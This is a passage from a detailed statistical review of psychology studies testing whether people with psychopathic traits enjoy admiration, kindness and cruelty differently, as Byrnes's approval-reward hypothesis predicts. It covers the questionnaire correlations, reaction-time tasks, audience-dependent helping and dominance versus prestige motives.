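| Enjoyment of | Interpersonal | Affective | Lifestyle | Antisocial | Total | Callous-unemotional (pupils) |
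|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | .10 / .21 / .03 | .01 / .06 / −.18 | .07 / .10 / −.02 | −.06 / −.09 / −.03 | .05 / .12 / −.07 | −.14 |
| Prosocial Interactions | −.39 / −.02 / −.25 | −.43 / −.26 / −.29 | −.27 / −.12 / −.27 | −.45 / −.22 / −.22 | −.45 / −.19 / −.30 | −.37 |
| Negative Social Potency | .65 / .60 / .60 | .63 / .56 / .45 | .50 / .36 / .53 | .60 / .32 / .49 | .70 / .58 / .63 | .39 |
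| Passivity | .12 / .20 / .17 | .08 / .18 / .08 | .11 / .07 / −.02 | .13 / −.03 / .09 | .14 / .15 / .10 | −.12 |
| Sexual Relationships | .14 / .31 / .28 | .15 / .30 / .20 | .34 / .45 / .34 | .05 / .16 / .10 | .20 / .41 / .29 | no items |
| Sociability | .07 / .05 / .05 | .00 / −.05 / −.10 | .15 / .21 / .17 | .07 / .00 / .04 | .08 / .08 / .05 | −.08 |

### Admiration

The total scores support neither Byrnes's prediction of less enjoyment of approval nor Foulkes and colleagues' expectation of more. The three adult correlations are .05, .12 and −.07, and their average, weighted by sample size, is about .04, with a margin of .07 either way. The link could be small and positive or very slightly negative, but not strongly negative. The weighted average for enjoyment of kindness is −.39.

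The results for the Interpersonal facet, which covers manipulativeness, come closest to what Foulkes and colleagues expected. The facet correlated with Admiration at .10 among the online adults and .21 among the men in London. Both correlations were significant by the team's threshold, but the first was very small, and controlling for age reduced it to .06, which was not significant. With the same adjustment, a weak negative correlation between Admiration and the Antisocial facet became significant, at −.10. Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues found a correlation of only .03 for the Interpersonal facet. If manipulative people do enjoy admiration more than others, the difference is small. The SRQ cannot distinguish enjoying admiration for itself from enjoying it for what it brings.

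The Affective facet is the fairest test of Byrnes's hypothesis because it measures callousness without mentioning praise. Its correlation with Admiration was .01 among the online adults and .06 among the men, so callous people in those samples enjoyed admiration about as much as anyone else. But the correlation was −.18 in the Aldridge-Waddon sample. On average, someone in that sample who scored two standard deviations above the mean on the Affective facet would fall at about the 36th percentile for enjoyment of admiration and the 28th for enjoyment of kindness. That is roughly what we would expect if a single weakened circuit produced both kinds of enjoyment.

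This result needs some caution because Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues calculated 48 correlations between personality traits and SRQ subscales without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of the 48 should be significant by chance, and this one was not far below the threshold (*p* = .031). They also call for replication in larger samples.

Their abstract states the finding more strongly, listing Admiration among the rewards that show "reduced" processing in both schizotypy and psychopathy. Their questionnaire results support this for only one of the four facets of psychopathy. The correlations for the other three facets are between −.03 and .03, and the correlation for the total score is −.07. In the discussion, they base the claim mainly on a reaction-time task that 42 of the same people took later. The abstract also omits their clearest finding of reduced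 enjoyment, the −.30 correlation for kind and fair relationships. Their introduction cites the earlier work by Foulkes and colleagues as evidence of *increased* enjoyment of admiration in psychopathy. Someone who read only these summaries could conclude that enjoyment of admiration is either reduced or increased in psychopathy, although in both papers its correlation with total psychopathic traits is close to zero.

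The data from pupils are better evidence that callousness is associated with less enjoyment of admiration. The correlation was −.14 in a large sample and remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is small, and much weaker than the −.37 for enjoyment of kindness. A pupil two standard deviations above the mean in callous-unemotional traits would on average be at the 39th percentile for enjoyment of admiration and the 23rd for enjoyment of kindness.

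The callous-unemotional scale had a reliability of only .30 in this sample, which means that pupils who agreed with one callous statement were hardly more likely to agree with the next. The usual correction for low reliability would raise the correlation with Admiration from −.14 to about −.30, which would support Byrnes more strongly, but it would also raise the correlation with enjoyment of kindness from −.37 to −.87, making callousness and dislike of kindness almost the same thing. The six items more likely measure a loose mixture of attitudes, in which case the size of the true correlation is unknown. Foulkes and colleagues recommend repeating the study with a longer scale.

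They also suggest that pupils and adults may read the Admiration items differently. An adult may think of flattery that helps get something out of people, while a 13-year-old may think of praise from teachers and parents, which a rebellious teenager may not want. This would weaken the support for Byrnes, since by his account even teenagers with a normal approval reward care little what most adults think. Researchers would have to ask about praise from friends and praise from teachers separately to tell the two explanations apart, and the SRQ has no separate items for them.

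The overall correlations could also be near zero because two opposite effects cancel out, with narcissism raising enjoyment of admiration in people with psychopathic traits and callousness lowering it. If narcissism and the four-item psychopathy scale correlated at .3, for example, the correlation between psychopathy and enjoyment of admiration among equally narcissistic people would be about −.19 instead of −.04. This would help Byrnes explain callous people who are not narcissistic, but not the grandiose and charming ones, who would still enjoy admiration a good deal.

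Holding enjoyment of kindness constant has the opposite effect. In the sample of 505, people who enjoyed kindness more also tended to enjoy admiration more (*r* = .35). People with stronger psychopathic traits enjoyed kindness less (*r* = −.45), which alone would predict a correlation of about −.45 × .35 = −.16 between psychopathic traits and enjoyment of admiration. The actual correlation was .05. Among people who enjoy kindness equally, those with stronger psychopathic traits therefore enjoy admiration more, with a correlation of about .25. For the Affective facet alone, the correlation is about .19. This counts against the idea that one circuit produces both pleasures and that psychopathy weakens it. It counts less against an innate approval reward with its own circuit.

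### Kindness and cruelty

Enjoyment of cruelty has the strongest and most consistent link with psychopathic traits. Total psychopathy scores correlated with Negative Social Potency at between .58 and .70 in the three adult samples, and every facet showed a clear positive correlation in all three. The link does not seem to depend much on sex. Foulkes and colleagues compared the men and women in their online sample and found five correlations that differed, but none involved cruelty, kindness or admiration.

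Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues put all four psychopathy facets and two schizotypal traits into a single model, and only the Interpersonal and Antisocial facets independently predicted Negative Social Potency. People who manipulate others and break rules reported more enjoyment of cruelty, and their callousness added little to the prediction. This may be partly because the subscale covers exploiting people as well as hurting them, and it is not clear which of these the high scorers enjoy.

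Overlap in the content of the items inflates such correlations. For example, *An exploration of trolling behaviours in Australian adolescents*, a survey that used the same subscale, gives "I enjoy tricking someone out of something" as one of the subscale's items. The survey's psychopathy scale includes "It's easy for me to manipulate people".

The link between psychopathic traits and enjoyment of kindness varies more from sample to sample. Among the online adults, every facet correlated negatively with Prosocial Interactions, and Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues found the same pattern with somewhat weaker correlations. Among the 110 men in London, only the Affective facet had a significant correlation (−.26). Foulkes and colleagues at one point count the Antisocial facet as well, but its correlation of −.22 did not pass their corrected threshold. The Interpersonal facet had almost no correlation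 among these men (−.02), compared with −.39 among the online adults.

The gap is more than three times what sampling error would typically produce, so the smaller sample cannot explain it. Foulkes and colleagues point out that the men came from a different population and answered with an experimenter present. Charming and manipulative students may well have wanted to appear kind, but the same men admitted to enjoying cruelty, which correlated .60 with the same facet. A more likely reason may be that manipulative young men at a university really do enjoy friendships that older, less sociable online workers with similar scores don't, though nobody has tested this.

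The Affective facet correlated negatively with pleasure in kindness every time, from −.26 to −.43 in adults, and so did callous-unemotional traits in the pupils. This loss of pleasure therefore seems to belong mainly to the callous side of psychopathy, as almost any theory would predict.

Enjoying cruelty also overlaps only partly with not enjoying kindness. In the sample of 505, the subscales for enjoying cruelty and enjoying kindness correlated at −.56, so they shared about 31% of their variance. Some people enjoy both, and others enjoy neither very much. In their paper on the questionnaire, Foulkes and colleagues warn against treating the two subscales as opposite ends of one scale.

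### Sex, parties and letting others decide

People with psychopathic traits do not report less enjoyment on most of the SRQ, which suggests that psychopathy does not dull every pleasure. In the three adult samples, their total psychopathy scores correlated at .20, .41 and .29 with enjoyment of sexual relationships, which presumably draws on a separate drive. The correlation was strongest for the impulsive Lifestyle facet, between .34 and .45.

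This is fairly good evidence against a general loss of pleasure. However, one of the three items is about enjoying "many sexual experiences", and impulsive people may agree with it because they like novelty, whether or not they get more pleasure from sex than others do. The SRQ also has no items on food, comfort or other pleasures that involve no one else.

People high on the Lifestyle facet also enjoyed parties and groups slightly more, with correlations of .15, .21 and .17, although the .21 was not significant. Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues found that this link held after controlling for schizotypal traits. Foulkes and colleagues suggest that parties attract people who like risk, for instance by offering a chance to take drugs. That would fit Byrnes's picture of people who are bored at rest and look for excitement, but people high on this facet could simply enjoy company. Sociability was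 not significantly correlated with callousness in any sample.

The results for Passivity are harder to interpret. Adults with psychopathic traits enjoyed letting other people take charge slightly more than average, despite their reputation for wanting control. In the paper on the questionnaire, Foulkes and colleagues suggest that the subscale may partly measure "social laziness", a wish to let others do the work. Callous pupils enjoyed passivity slightly less than average (−.12), possibly because for them it meant obeying adults.

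### What "inverted social reward" describes

The correlation of −.45 means that people with stronger psychopathic traits enjoy kindness less than other people do, but it does not show that they dislike kindness or enjoy cruelty more. Foulkes and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they call the pattern "inverted social reward", "in which being cruel is enjoyable and being kind is not", and when they write that people with high levels of psychopathic traits find kindness unappealing.

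The average scores show how much this matters. Most people rate kindness close to the top of the seven-point scale and cruelty close to the bottom, so a person can move a long way from the average without reversing the order. If the relationship is a straight line, the expected score of someone two standard deviations above the mean in psychopathic traits is

expected score = average score + 2 × *r* × standard deviation of the subscale.

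The standard deviations in the sample of 505 were 1.09 for cruelty, 0.85 for kindness and 1.14 for admiration, which gives

- cruelty: 2.04 + 2 × .70 × 1.09 ≈ 3.6
- kindness: 5.98 − 2 × .45 × 0.85 ≈ 5.2
- admiration: 5.09 + 2 × .05 × 1.14 ≈ 5.2

The neutral point is 4, so a typical person in the top 2% for psychopathic traits would mildly agree that they enjoy being kind and mildly disagree that they enjoy being cruel. They would enjoy kindness and admiration about equally, whereas the average person prefers kindness. The results for the pupils are similar, with expected scores of 3.7 for cruelty and 5.1 for kindness. Among the adults, the expected score for cruelty exceeds the score for kindness only beyond about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 3,400 would reach if scores followed a bell curve.

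Individuals differ from the typical case. On the same assumptions, about one in ten of the people two standard deviations above the mean would enjoy cruelty more than kindness, and the word "inverted" would fit them. The true share could well be different, because cruelty scores bunch up near the bottom of the scale and do not follow a bell curve. Foulkes and colleagues published their raw data with the paper, so anyone could check this quickly by counting the people whose cruelty score is higher than their kindness score.

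The difference between reduced and absent pleasure matters for Byrnes's hypothesis. Compared with other people, those with high scores enjoy kindness only somewhat less and admiration hardly less at all.

### How far to trust the answers

If deceitful volunteers hid their cruelty and exaggerated their kindness, both correlations would appear weaker than they are. Because the correlation with cruelty is still very strong, they cannot all have hidden their cruelty.

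Differences in frankness could bias the results in the other direction, because some volunteers admit unflattering things about themselves more freely than others. A frank person will score higher on the psychopathy scale and on enjoyment of cruelty, and lower on enjoyment of kindness, than an equally callous but more guarded person. This would exaggerate the pattern that Foulkes and colleagues call inverted. The effect on the correlation between psychopathy and Admiration depends on whether people find it embarrassing to say they enjoy praise. If they do, frankness would raise the correlation and could hide a small real loss of enjoyment. None of these analyses adjusts for frankness.

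The samples also contain few high scorers, and none of the samples comes from a prison or a clinic. Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental illness diagnosis or recent drug dependence, which probably removed some of the most impulsive and antisocial volunteers. Foulkes and colleagues say researchers still need to look for the same pattern in clinical samples.

Only about six of the 505 online adults would be expected to meet the clinical standard for psychopathy, so the near-zero correlations for Admiration could miss a deficit confined to such people. Suppose those six had almost no approval reward, and scored three standard deviations above the mean for psychopathic traits and two below it for enjoyment of admiration. They would lower the overall correlation by only about .07, and a slight positive link among the other 499 people would be enough to cancel that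 out. The SRQ studies are therefore strong evidence against the milder form of Byrnes's prediction, in which enjoyment of admiration falls steadily as psychopathic traits rise, but a small group at the extreme may still have lost that enjoyment altogether.

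## Wanting approval for itself and wanting it for its uses

Byrnes could defend his prediction about admiration against the adult questionnaire results in two ways. He could say that people with psychopathic traits enjoy admiration only because it helps them use others, or that psychopathy is so rare that the average would hardly change even if psychopaths didn't enjoy admiration at all. The evidence counts against the first defense, but it doesn't rule out a small group who don't enjoy admiration at all.

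### What the Admiration items measure

Attention, liking, admiration and approval do not always occur together. An actor being booed has the audience's attention but not its liking, admiration or approval. People may like a kind, dull neighbour without admiring him, and junior doctors may admire a surgeon they dislike. A mother can approve of how her son tidied his room without admiring him for it. Byrnes's approval reward covers liking, admiration and approval, because each involves somebody feeling good about a person or something that person did. In his account, attention alone is not rewarding, but it raises arousal, which strengthens the effect of the other person's feelings.

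The Admiration subscale mixes these together. Foulkes and colleagues describe it as enjoyment of being flattered and liked and gaining positive attention. Their first list of social rewards had separate entries for being admired, being accepted and being popular, but the finished questionnaire covers all three with only four items. Those items seem to measure mainly the enjoyment of being the centre of attention. Among the 505 online adults, people who enjoyed admiration also tended to enjoy parties and groups (*r* = .53) and to be narcissistic (.42). They were hardly more agreeable than other people (.05), and friendly relationships were only slightly more important to them as a goal (.16). Someone who loves applause but doesn't care what close friends think could therefore score high.

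Byrnes could therefore object that the subscale misses the quiet approval of people who matter. But this objection doesn't help him much. His proposed circuit should respond strongly to a flattering audience, so a weak circuit should dull the pleasure of flattery too.

### Admiration as a tool

Something can have intrinsic value to a person, who wants it for itself, or instrumental value, if the person wants it for what it brings. Foulkes and colleagues suggest that admiration has instrumental value for people high on the Interpersonal facet, because an admirer is easier to manipulate. Suppose Dana sells worthless investments. Clients who admire her ask fewer questions and sign sooner, so she works hard to impress her clients.

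The questionnaire measures what people enjoy, not what they find useful, so Dana's sales technique need not raise her score. But in Byrnes's own theory, people can come to enjoy something they first wanted only as a means. After enough admiring looks had led to signatures, Dana would enjoy the looks themselves, and she could honestly agree that she enjoys recognition.

If people with psychopathic traits enjoyed admiration mainly because it is useful, manipulative people should enjoy it more than most. But they hardly did among the 505 adults, who also completed a short measure of Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. It correlated at only .05 with enjoyment of admiration. Narcissism correlated much more strongly, at .42, though partly because a desire for admiration is part of what narcissism means. The Interpersonal facet correlated somewhat more strongly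 than Machiavellianism, but still weakly.

Among the online adults and the men in London, callousness made almost no difference to enjoyment of admiration. So the explanation also requires a learned pleasure to replace, at every level of callousness, almost exactly the innate pleasure that callous people are supposed to lack. This coincidence is possible, but the theory doesn't predict it.

Byrnes in particular faces a further problem. If Dana can learn to enjoy compliments because they lead to sales, other people could learn to enjoy them because they lead to friendship, jobs and help, so approval reward need not be innate. Byrnes could answer that Dana's clients sign within moments of admiring her, whereas most people wait much longer for the benefits of approval. But most of the callous volunteers were presumably not confidence tricksters, and they would wait as long as anyone else.

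A learned taste for admiration should fade when admiration no longer brings other benefits, and it should be weaker when the admirer has nothing to offer. An innate taste should persist in both cases, but the questionnaire has no items about either.

### A real appetite for admiration

Foulkes and colleagues also offer narcissism as a simpler explanation. On this reading, a charming and grandiose person with psychopathic traits wants approval for its own sake, perhaps more than most people do, and lacks only concern for the people who give it.

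Byrnes guesses that narcissistic personality disorder, which he distinguishes from everyday narcissism, comes from an unusually strong rise in arousal when people get attention from others. This would make approval reward unusually strong, so the low-arousal kind of psychopathy would be close to the disorder's opposite. If everyday narcissism had the same cause, narcissism and psychopathy should seldom occur together, but they often do. Byrnes can keep both ideas by saying that the grandiose, charming people who score high on psychopathy scales have a different condition from the low-arousal people he means. His hypothesis would then apply to only some of the people clinicians and researchers call psychopathic.

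Researchers could check this with the existing data, because the same 505 people completed scales for narcissism, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of admiration. If callous people with low narcissism report enjoying admiration as much as other people with equally low narcissism, then narcissism does not explain why the predicted deficit is missing.

### Reaction times for Likes and applause

In their reaction-time study, Foulkes and colleagues had the men in London press a key for a Facebook "Like" or a pound sign. Each trial began with a cue showing whether a fast response had no chance, a 50% chance or a certainty of earning a point. Two seconds after the cue appeared, a green square came up, and a man who pressed the space bar within half a second could see "+1" beside the symbol. The Like and pound versions ran about 40 minutes apart, in an order that varied between participants. The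 researchers excluded eight of the 110 men because more than a fifth of their trials were invalid, leaving 102.

The men responded faster when a point was more likely. They were equally fast for Likes and pounds, and no facet of psychopathy correlated significantly with speed for either symbol. The researchers then subtracted each man's time for Likes from his time for pounds. Men with stronger Interpersonal traits were faster for Likes *relative to* pounds, the opposite of what Foulkes and colleagues had expected. In the table below, a positive correlation means slower responses in the Pound and Like columns, and faster responses for Likes relative to pounds in the last column. The analysis controlled for how much each man used Facebook.

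| Facet and chance of a point | Pound | Like | Pound minus Like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal, no chance | −.02 | −.11 | .13 |
| Interpersonal, 50% | .02 | −.20 | .30 |
| Interpersonal, certain | .09 | −.14 | .27 |
| Affective, no chance | .08 | .03 | .08 |
| Affective, 50% | .03 | .01 | .02 |
| Affective, certain | .04 | .05 | −.02 |

The two significant results are .30 and .27. It may seem odd that subtracting one weak result from another gives a stronger one, but subtraction removes each man's general quickness, which otherwise hides small differences. If times vary equally in the two tasks,

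*r* with the difference = (*r* for pounds − *r* for Likes) / √(2 × (1 − correlation between the two times)).

If the men's times in the two tasks correlate at .7, the 50% row gives (.02 + .20) / √.6 ≈ .28, close to the .30 that the researchers found. A difference score is hard to interpret because it depends on both correlations. When a point was certain, .09 of the .23 gap between them came from *slower* responses to pounds, so part of the apparent eagerness for Likes may be a lack of interest in money.

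The results also call for caution because the study reports 45 correlations between psychopathy scores and reaction times or difference scores. Foulkes and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, and by a rough calculation both results remain significant after correction across the 15 difference scores, but not across all 45 correlations. The men also received a flat £10 whatever they scored, so the pound signs had no monetary value. A man who sped up may have liked the symbol, or just liked winning. Byrnes's circuit responds to another person's apparent pleasure, but no other person gave the Likes in this study.

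The Likes were useless, though, so the result doesn't fit well with the idea that manipulative men want approval only when it gets them something. For that idea to hold, the men would need a habit of valuing Likes that carries over to useless ones. The Affective rows are more relevant to Byrnes, and they show no sign that callous men made less effort for a Like. With 102 men, the margin of error is about .19 either way, so a modest reduction in effort is still possible.

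In the first of two tasks run by Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues, 135 people chose an avatar and tried to win animated rewards for it by responding faster than their own practice average. A coin dropped into the avatar's money jar, the avatar took part in a social scene, or, on neutral trials, it stood still. People hit the target more often for money (71%) and social scenes (71%) than for the neutral avatar (61%), so the rewards motivated them to some extent. Psychopathic traits had no significant link with speed or accuracy. However, the social scenes included both receiving applause and bullying someone, and if callous people cared less about applause and more about bullying, the two effects could cancel out.

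The second task separated the scenes, but only 42 of the participants took it, all undergraduates and mostly women. On average, they responded to applause in 247 milliseconds and to bullying in 360. People with stronger Antisocial traits were less accurate when they could win applause (*r* = −.31), and Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues take this as a sign that admiration interests these people less.

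The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Of the 50 correlations between psychopathy scores and task performance in the results table, two were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. People with stronger Antisocial traits were also somewhat less accurate for parties and for the neutral avatar (−.27 and −.21), which suggests general carelessness. They were not meaningfully slower for applause (.07), and callous participants were if anything faster for it (−.24), though they were also faster for the neutral avatar (−.18).

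It is also doubtful that the task measures enjoyment of admiration. Participants' performance for applause did not correlate significantly with their scores on the Admiration subscale. Those who said they enjoyed admiration more were significantly faster only for the avatar that stood still. *Associations between age, social reward processing and social anxiety symptoms* (2023) proposed a similar check for the Like task, predicting that people who enjoy approval would do better when playing for Likes but not for money. Until a task passes such a check, its results, whether null or positive, provide little evidence about Byrnes's hypothesis.

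### Helping with and without an audience

If people with psychopathic traits care about approval only when it is useful, they should help others mainly when somebody is watching. White (2013), in *Who cares when nobody is watching?*, surveyed 539 students, three quarters of them women. The survey measured "primary" psychopathy, which combines callousness with selfish manipulation, and three kinds of helping. One item on public helping was "I can help others best when people are watching me", one on anonymous helping was about helping people who don't know who helped them, and one on altruistic helping was about helping with nothing to gain.

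Primary psychopathy correlated at .45 with public helping, −.19 with anonymous helping and −.56 with altruistic helping. Secondary psychopathy, the impulsive side, had a much weaker correlation with public helping (.15) and no significant correlation with anonymous helping. On the five-point scale, the average student scored about 2.1 per item for public helping and 3.0 for anonymous helping, and so claimed to prefer helping unseen. If the relationships are linear, a student two standard deviations above the mean in primary psychopathy would score about 2.9 and 2.7. Such a student would have little preference between the two and would not be especially keen to help in public.

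White expected this pattern because public helping offers a chance to charm people, gain status or look like a hero. That is compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis if status is only a means to something else. But wanting to look like a hero could equally be a desire for admiration in itself, which Byrnes says these people lack. *Distinct prosocial behaviors associated with persistent symptom trajectories in psychiatric disorders* (2026), a study of 4,484 adult patients, interprets frequent public helping as a sign of greater dependence on social approval, which is almost the opposite of the manipulation account.

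White also tested whether low empathy explains the association between primary psychopathy and public helping. After controlling for secondary psychopathy, it accounted for only about a seventh of the association. Something else must explain most of it. People high in primary psychopathy may enjoy having an audience more, or they may just be more willing to admit to a selfish motive, as people do when they say that they help best when watched. The students who said this tended to score very low on altruism (−.66).

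It is not clear which part of primary psychopathy is responsible. White reports that public helping correlates at .46 with callousness and .24 with egocentricity. But the introduction describes a four-item callousness scale and a ten-item egocentricity scale, while the methods section reverses the lengths. If the introduction is right and the labels were switched, the stronger correlation is with egocentricity, and the result is weaker evidence about the callous people to whom Byrnes's hypothesis applies most directly.

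Narcissism could produce the same pattern. Song, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *I'm More Prosocial than Others*, surveyed 932 people and found that narcissism predicted helping in public but not helping anonymously. In two experiments, with 200 and 170 participants, they used stories to put some people in a more narcissistic frame of mind, which led them to donate more real money in public. White didn't measure narcissism, so the students who liked to help in front of others may have been the narcissistic ones.

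An experiment with an audience also needs one that ordinary people respond to. PsyPost reports a study in 20 countries in which making people's choices visible had almost no effect on how generous they were. The onlookers were anonymous strangers, and the participants used pseudonyms. Byrnes would expect little effect, since such an audience is neither important nor present. But if ordinary people don't respond to an audience, researchers can't learn anything from finding that people with psychopathy don't respond either.

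A better experiment would vary how much the audience matters to participants and how useful it is to them. Participants could donate in front of someone who will soon decide whether to hire them, or in front of someone they admire who can do nothing for them. Byrnes's hypothesis predicts that people with psychopathy would give more in front of the employer but not in front of the person they admire. If narcissism explains their interest in admiration, they should give more in front of both.

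### Embarrassment and pride

Byrnes's account also predicts little embarrassment and little fear of being judged badly. Finding this in people with psychopathy would not be strong evidence for Byrnes, because an older theory, that they are fearless in general, predicts it too. Someone who isn't afraid of heights or electric shocks may not be afraid of ridicule either. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to compare fear of ridicule with fear of physical harm in the same people. Byrnes should expect the fear of ridicule to be weaker. Researchers would also need to measure the facets of psychopathy separately, since, as White notes, the impulsive side goes with more emotional distress.

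The psychologist David Lykken thought that a fearless temperament could lead to either psychopathy or heroism. Warm parenting or healthy self-esteem could turn a fearless child towards heroism. If so, such a child can still respond to affection and take pride in doing well, even though threats have little effect.

In *Psychopathy and Pride*, Costello, Unterberger and colleagues (2018) tested Lykken's idea in 339 adults from the community. They separated fearless dominance, which is similar to boldness, from self-centred impulsivity. They also separated authentic pride, which people feel about real achievements, from hubristic pride, which is closer to arrogance. The two components of psychopathy related differently to pride, so it matters which kinds of psychopathy and pride researchers measure. If pride depends on imagining other people's approval, as Byrnes thinks, this finding makes it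 less likely that one weak drive affects everyone with psychopathic traits in the same way. But people may also feel proud of meeting their own standards, and a questionnaire may not distinguish that from pride based on imagined approval.

### Enjoying admiration less without being callous

Autistic traits are a useful comparison because people with more of them do tend to enjoy admiration less. In *Common and Distinct Impacts of Autistic Traits and Alexithymia on Social Reward*, Foulkes, Bird and colleagues (2015) gave the Social Reward Questionnaire to 472 American adults online. They also measured alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's emotions that affects about half of autistic people. In the table, the correlations for autistic traits and alexithymia control for age and sex, and those for psychopathic traits come from the earlier sample of 505.

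| Enjoyment of | Psychopathic traits | Autistic traits | Alexithymia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | .05 | −.25 | −.18 |
| Kind and fair relationships | −.45 | −.33 | −.42 |
| Cruelty and using others | .70 | .17 | .41 |
| Parties and groups | .08 | −.58 | −.28 |

The Admiration subscale can therefore pick up reduced enjoyment in an ordinary online sample, and not only the heightened enjoyment that goes with narcissism.

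People with more autistic traits also reported slightly more enjoyment of cruelty, but this link disappeared when Foulkes and colleagues included alexithymia in the same model. The link between autistic traits and lower enjoyment of admiration barely changed. Autistic traits still predicted somewhat less enjoyment of kindness, though alexithymia accounted for much of that link. So a low Admiration score does not by itself indicate callousness.

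This makes it harder to treat weak enjoyment of approval as the main source of callous behaviour, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, who thinks people with psychopathy lack sympathy reward as well as approval reward. The reduction is also modest. Someone two standard deviations above the mean in autistic traits would be at about the 31st percentile for enjoyment of admiration and still score about 4.4 out of 7, just above neutral. A person with no approval reward at all might behave quite differently.

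The same low score can also have different causes. Foulkes and colleagues suggest that enjoying admiration may depend on the ability to picture what others think, which autistic people can find difficult. They add that many autistic people are lonely, so some may want company but report little enjoyment because social contact has often confused them. Byrnes guesses that some autistic people react so strongly to attention that it becomes unpleasant and they learn to avoid it. That would be nearly the opposite of the low arousal he proposes for psychopathy, but either could lead someone to disagree with "I enjoy achieving recognition from others".

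### A small group could disappear in the average

The earlier example of six people among 505 can be extended to groups of any size. Suppose that 1% of people have almost no approval reward, and that they again score three standard deviations above everyone else in psychopathic traits and two below in enjoyment of admiration. Within this group, and among the other 99%, the two scores are unrelated. If *p* is the group's share of the population, the covariance, which measures how far the two scores move together, is

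*p*(1 − *p*) × 3 × (−2) = .01 × .99 × (−6) ≈ −.059.

The group also widens the spread of both scores a little. If each score has a variance of 1 within the groups, the total variances are 1 + .0099 × 9 ≈ 1.09 for psychopathic traits and 1 + .0099 × 4 ≈ 1.04 for admiration. The overall correlation is therefore

−.059 / √(1.09 × 1.04) ≈ −.06.

If 1% of people had lost nearly all enjoyment of social approval, most researchers would call the resulting correlation negligible. The correlation would be about −.03 if 0.5% of people were affected and −.22 if 5% were. The adult studies would almost certainly have detected a correlation of −.22.

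The other 99% would need a positive correlation of about .10 to bring the overall correlation up to the adult samples' average of .04, and narcissism could easily produce that. The Affective facet's average correlation is −.02, with a margin of about .07 either way, so −.06 is well within the range even without a positive correlation among the other 99%.

This defense does not explain why moderately callous adults mostly enjoy admiration as much as other people do. Byrnes would have to say either that the drive fails in a few people and stays near normal in the rest, or that narcissism and learned uses for admiration hide its decline in all but those few.

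Larger surveys of ordinary people would be an inefficient way to find the missing group. A survey would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −.06, and a slight downward trend across the whole population could produce the same result. A study of people who meet the interview standard for psychopathy could be much smaller. If they scored two standard deviations lower on Admiration, ten of them and ten comparison volunteers would usually be enough to show it. If only a third of them belonged to the low-arousal group, the average gap would shrink to about two thirds of a standard deviation, and the study would need roughly 36 people in each sample. It would also need to measure each person's narcissism and show individual scores, because the psychopathy sample could include both a few people with no interest in admiration and others who crave it.

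## Dominance, cruelty and prestige

A person who doesn't care about being admired may still want power over other people. Byrnes can accept this because he thinks admiration and power satisfy different drives. The Negative Social Potency subscale mixes power with cruelty and exploitation, so its correlation of .70 with psychopathic traits is weaker support for an appetite for power than it seems. Byrnes's theory has trouble explaining enjoyment of cruelty.

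### Two routes to status

*Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, 2010) builds on an earlier distinction between dominance, which rests on intimidation, and prestige, which rests on skill or expertise. *Dominance and prestige*, a short review, adds that the traits that earn prestige depend on the group, so academics may respect intelligence while a sports team may respect strength. People who seek prestige also tend to be well liked.

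Dominance and prestige can both bring influence and attention. Cheng et al. (2013) found that dominant people gained influence even though others didn't like them much. In a second study, the researchers tracked the gaze of people watching clips of group discussions. Viewers looked more at dominant members and at prestigious members than at members who were neither. Someone who enjoys being the centre of attention can therefore get that attention through either dominance or prestige. This matters because the Admiration items seem to measure mainly that enjoyment.

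In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes describes dominance and prestige in terms of who gets their way. If Alice is dominant, Beth also wants to decide but gives in because she fears offending Alice. If Alice has prestige, Beth wants Alice to decide because she admires her. Byrnes treats these as caricatures, since an employee who flatters the boss to get a promotion fits neither.

Byrnes assigns prestige and dominance to different drives because the brain would have to detect different things. For approval reward, it would have to detect another person's pleasure, and for the "drive to feel feared", signs of submission, such as a rat rolling onto its back. He doubts that there is a separate innate drive to lead. He thinks people want to lead partly because of these two drives and partly for practical reasons, such as getting to choose the restaurant and the topic of conversation.

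Byrnes notes that people often let others lead to avoid blame and guilt if things go wrong. A person who feels little guilt and doesn't mind disapproval has less reason to hold back, so they could be very domineering even if their drive to be feared is ordinary or absent. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether psychopathy leaves the enjoyment of dominance intact or increases it.

### What Negative Social Potency measures

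The Social Reward Questionnaire has no dominance subscale; the closest is Negative Social Potency. A person who agrees with its item about tricking someone out of something may enjoy the money, their own cleverness or the victim's loss. Neither that item nor the one about embarrassing others mentions authority, obedience or fear.

The items ended up together because people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. That doesn't mean they all measure the same pleasure. Suppose that the subscale were an equal mix of enjoying cruelty and enjoying control, and that the two correlated at .5. Then

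.70 = (*r* with cruelty + *r* with control) / √(2 × 1.5),

so the two correlations would have to add up to about 1.21. Psychopathic traits could correlate at about .6 with each, at .8 with cruelty and .4 with control, or the other way round. The observed figure is equally compatible with all three.

Adults with psychopathic traits have slightly raised Passivity scores, which one would not expect from people who love being in control. This is only weak evidence against a taste for power, because someone might enjoy both giving orders and leaving the work to others.

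### Direct measures of the two motives

In *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence*, Tackett, Brandes and colleagues (2025) surveyed 388 American adolescents aged 13 to 18 and, for comparison, 563 university students aged 18 to 23. They measured dominance and prestige motives separately, with seven yes-or-no items for each. One dominance item was "I think I would enjoy having authority over other people", and one prestige item was about wanting an important job "where people look up to me".

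The table shows how the adolescents' motives correlated with their descriptions of their own personalities.

| Trait | Dominance motive | Prestige motive |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance-egocentrism | .38 | .02 |
| Lack of empathy | −.03 | −.30 |
| Agreeableness | −.07 | .20 |
| Narcissistic traits | .17 | .05 |
| Impulsivity | −.03 | −.16 |
| Extraversion | .54 | .31 |

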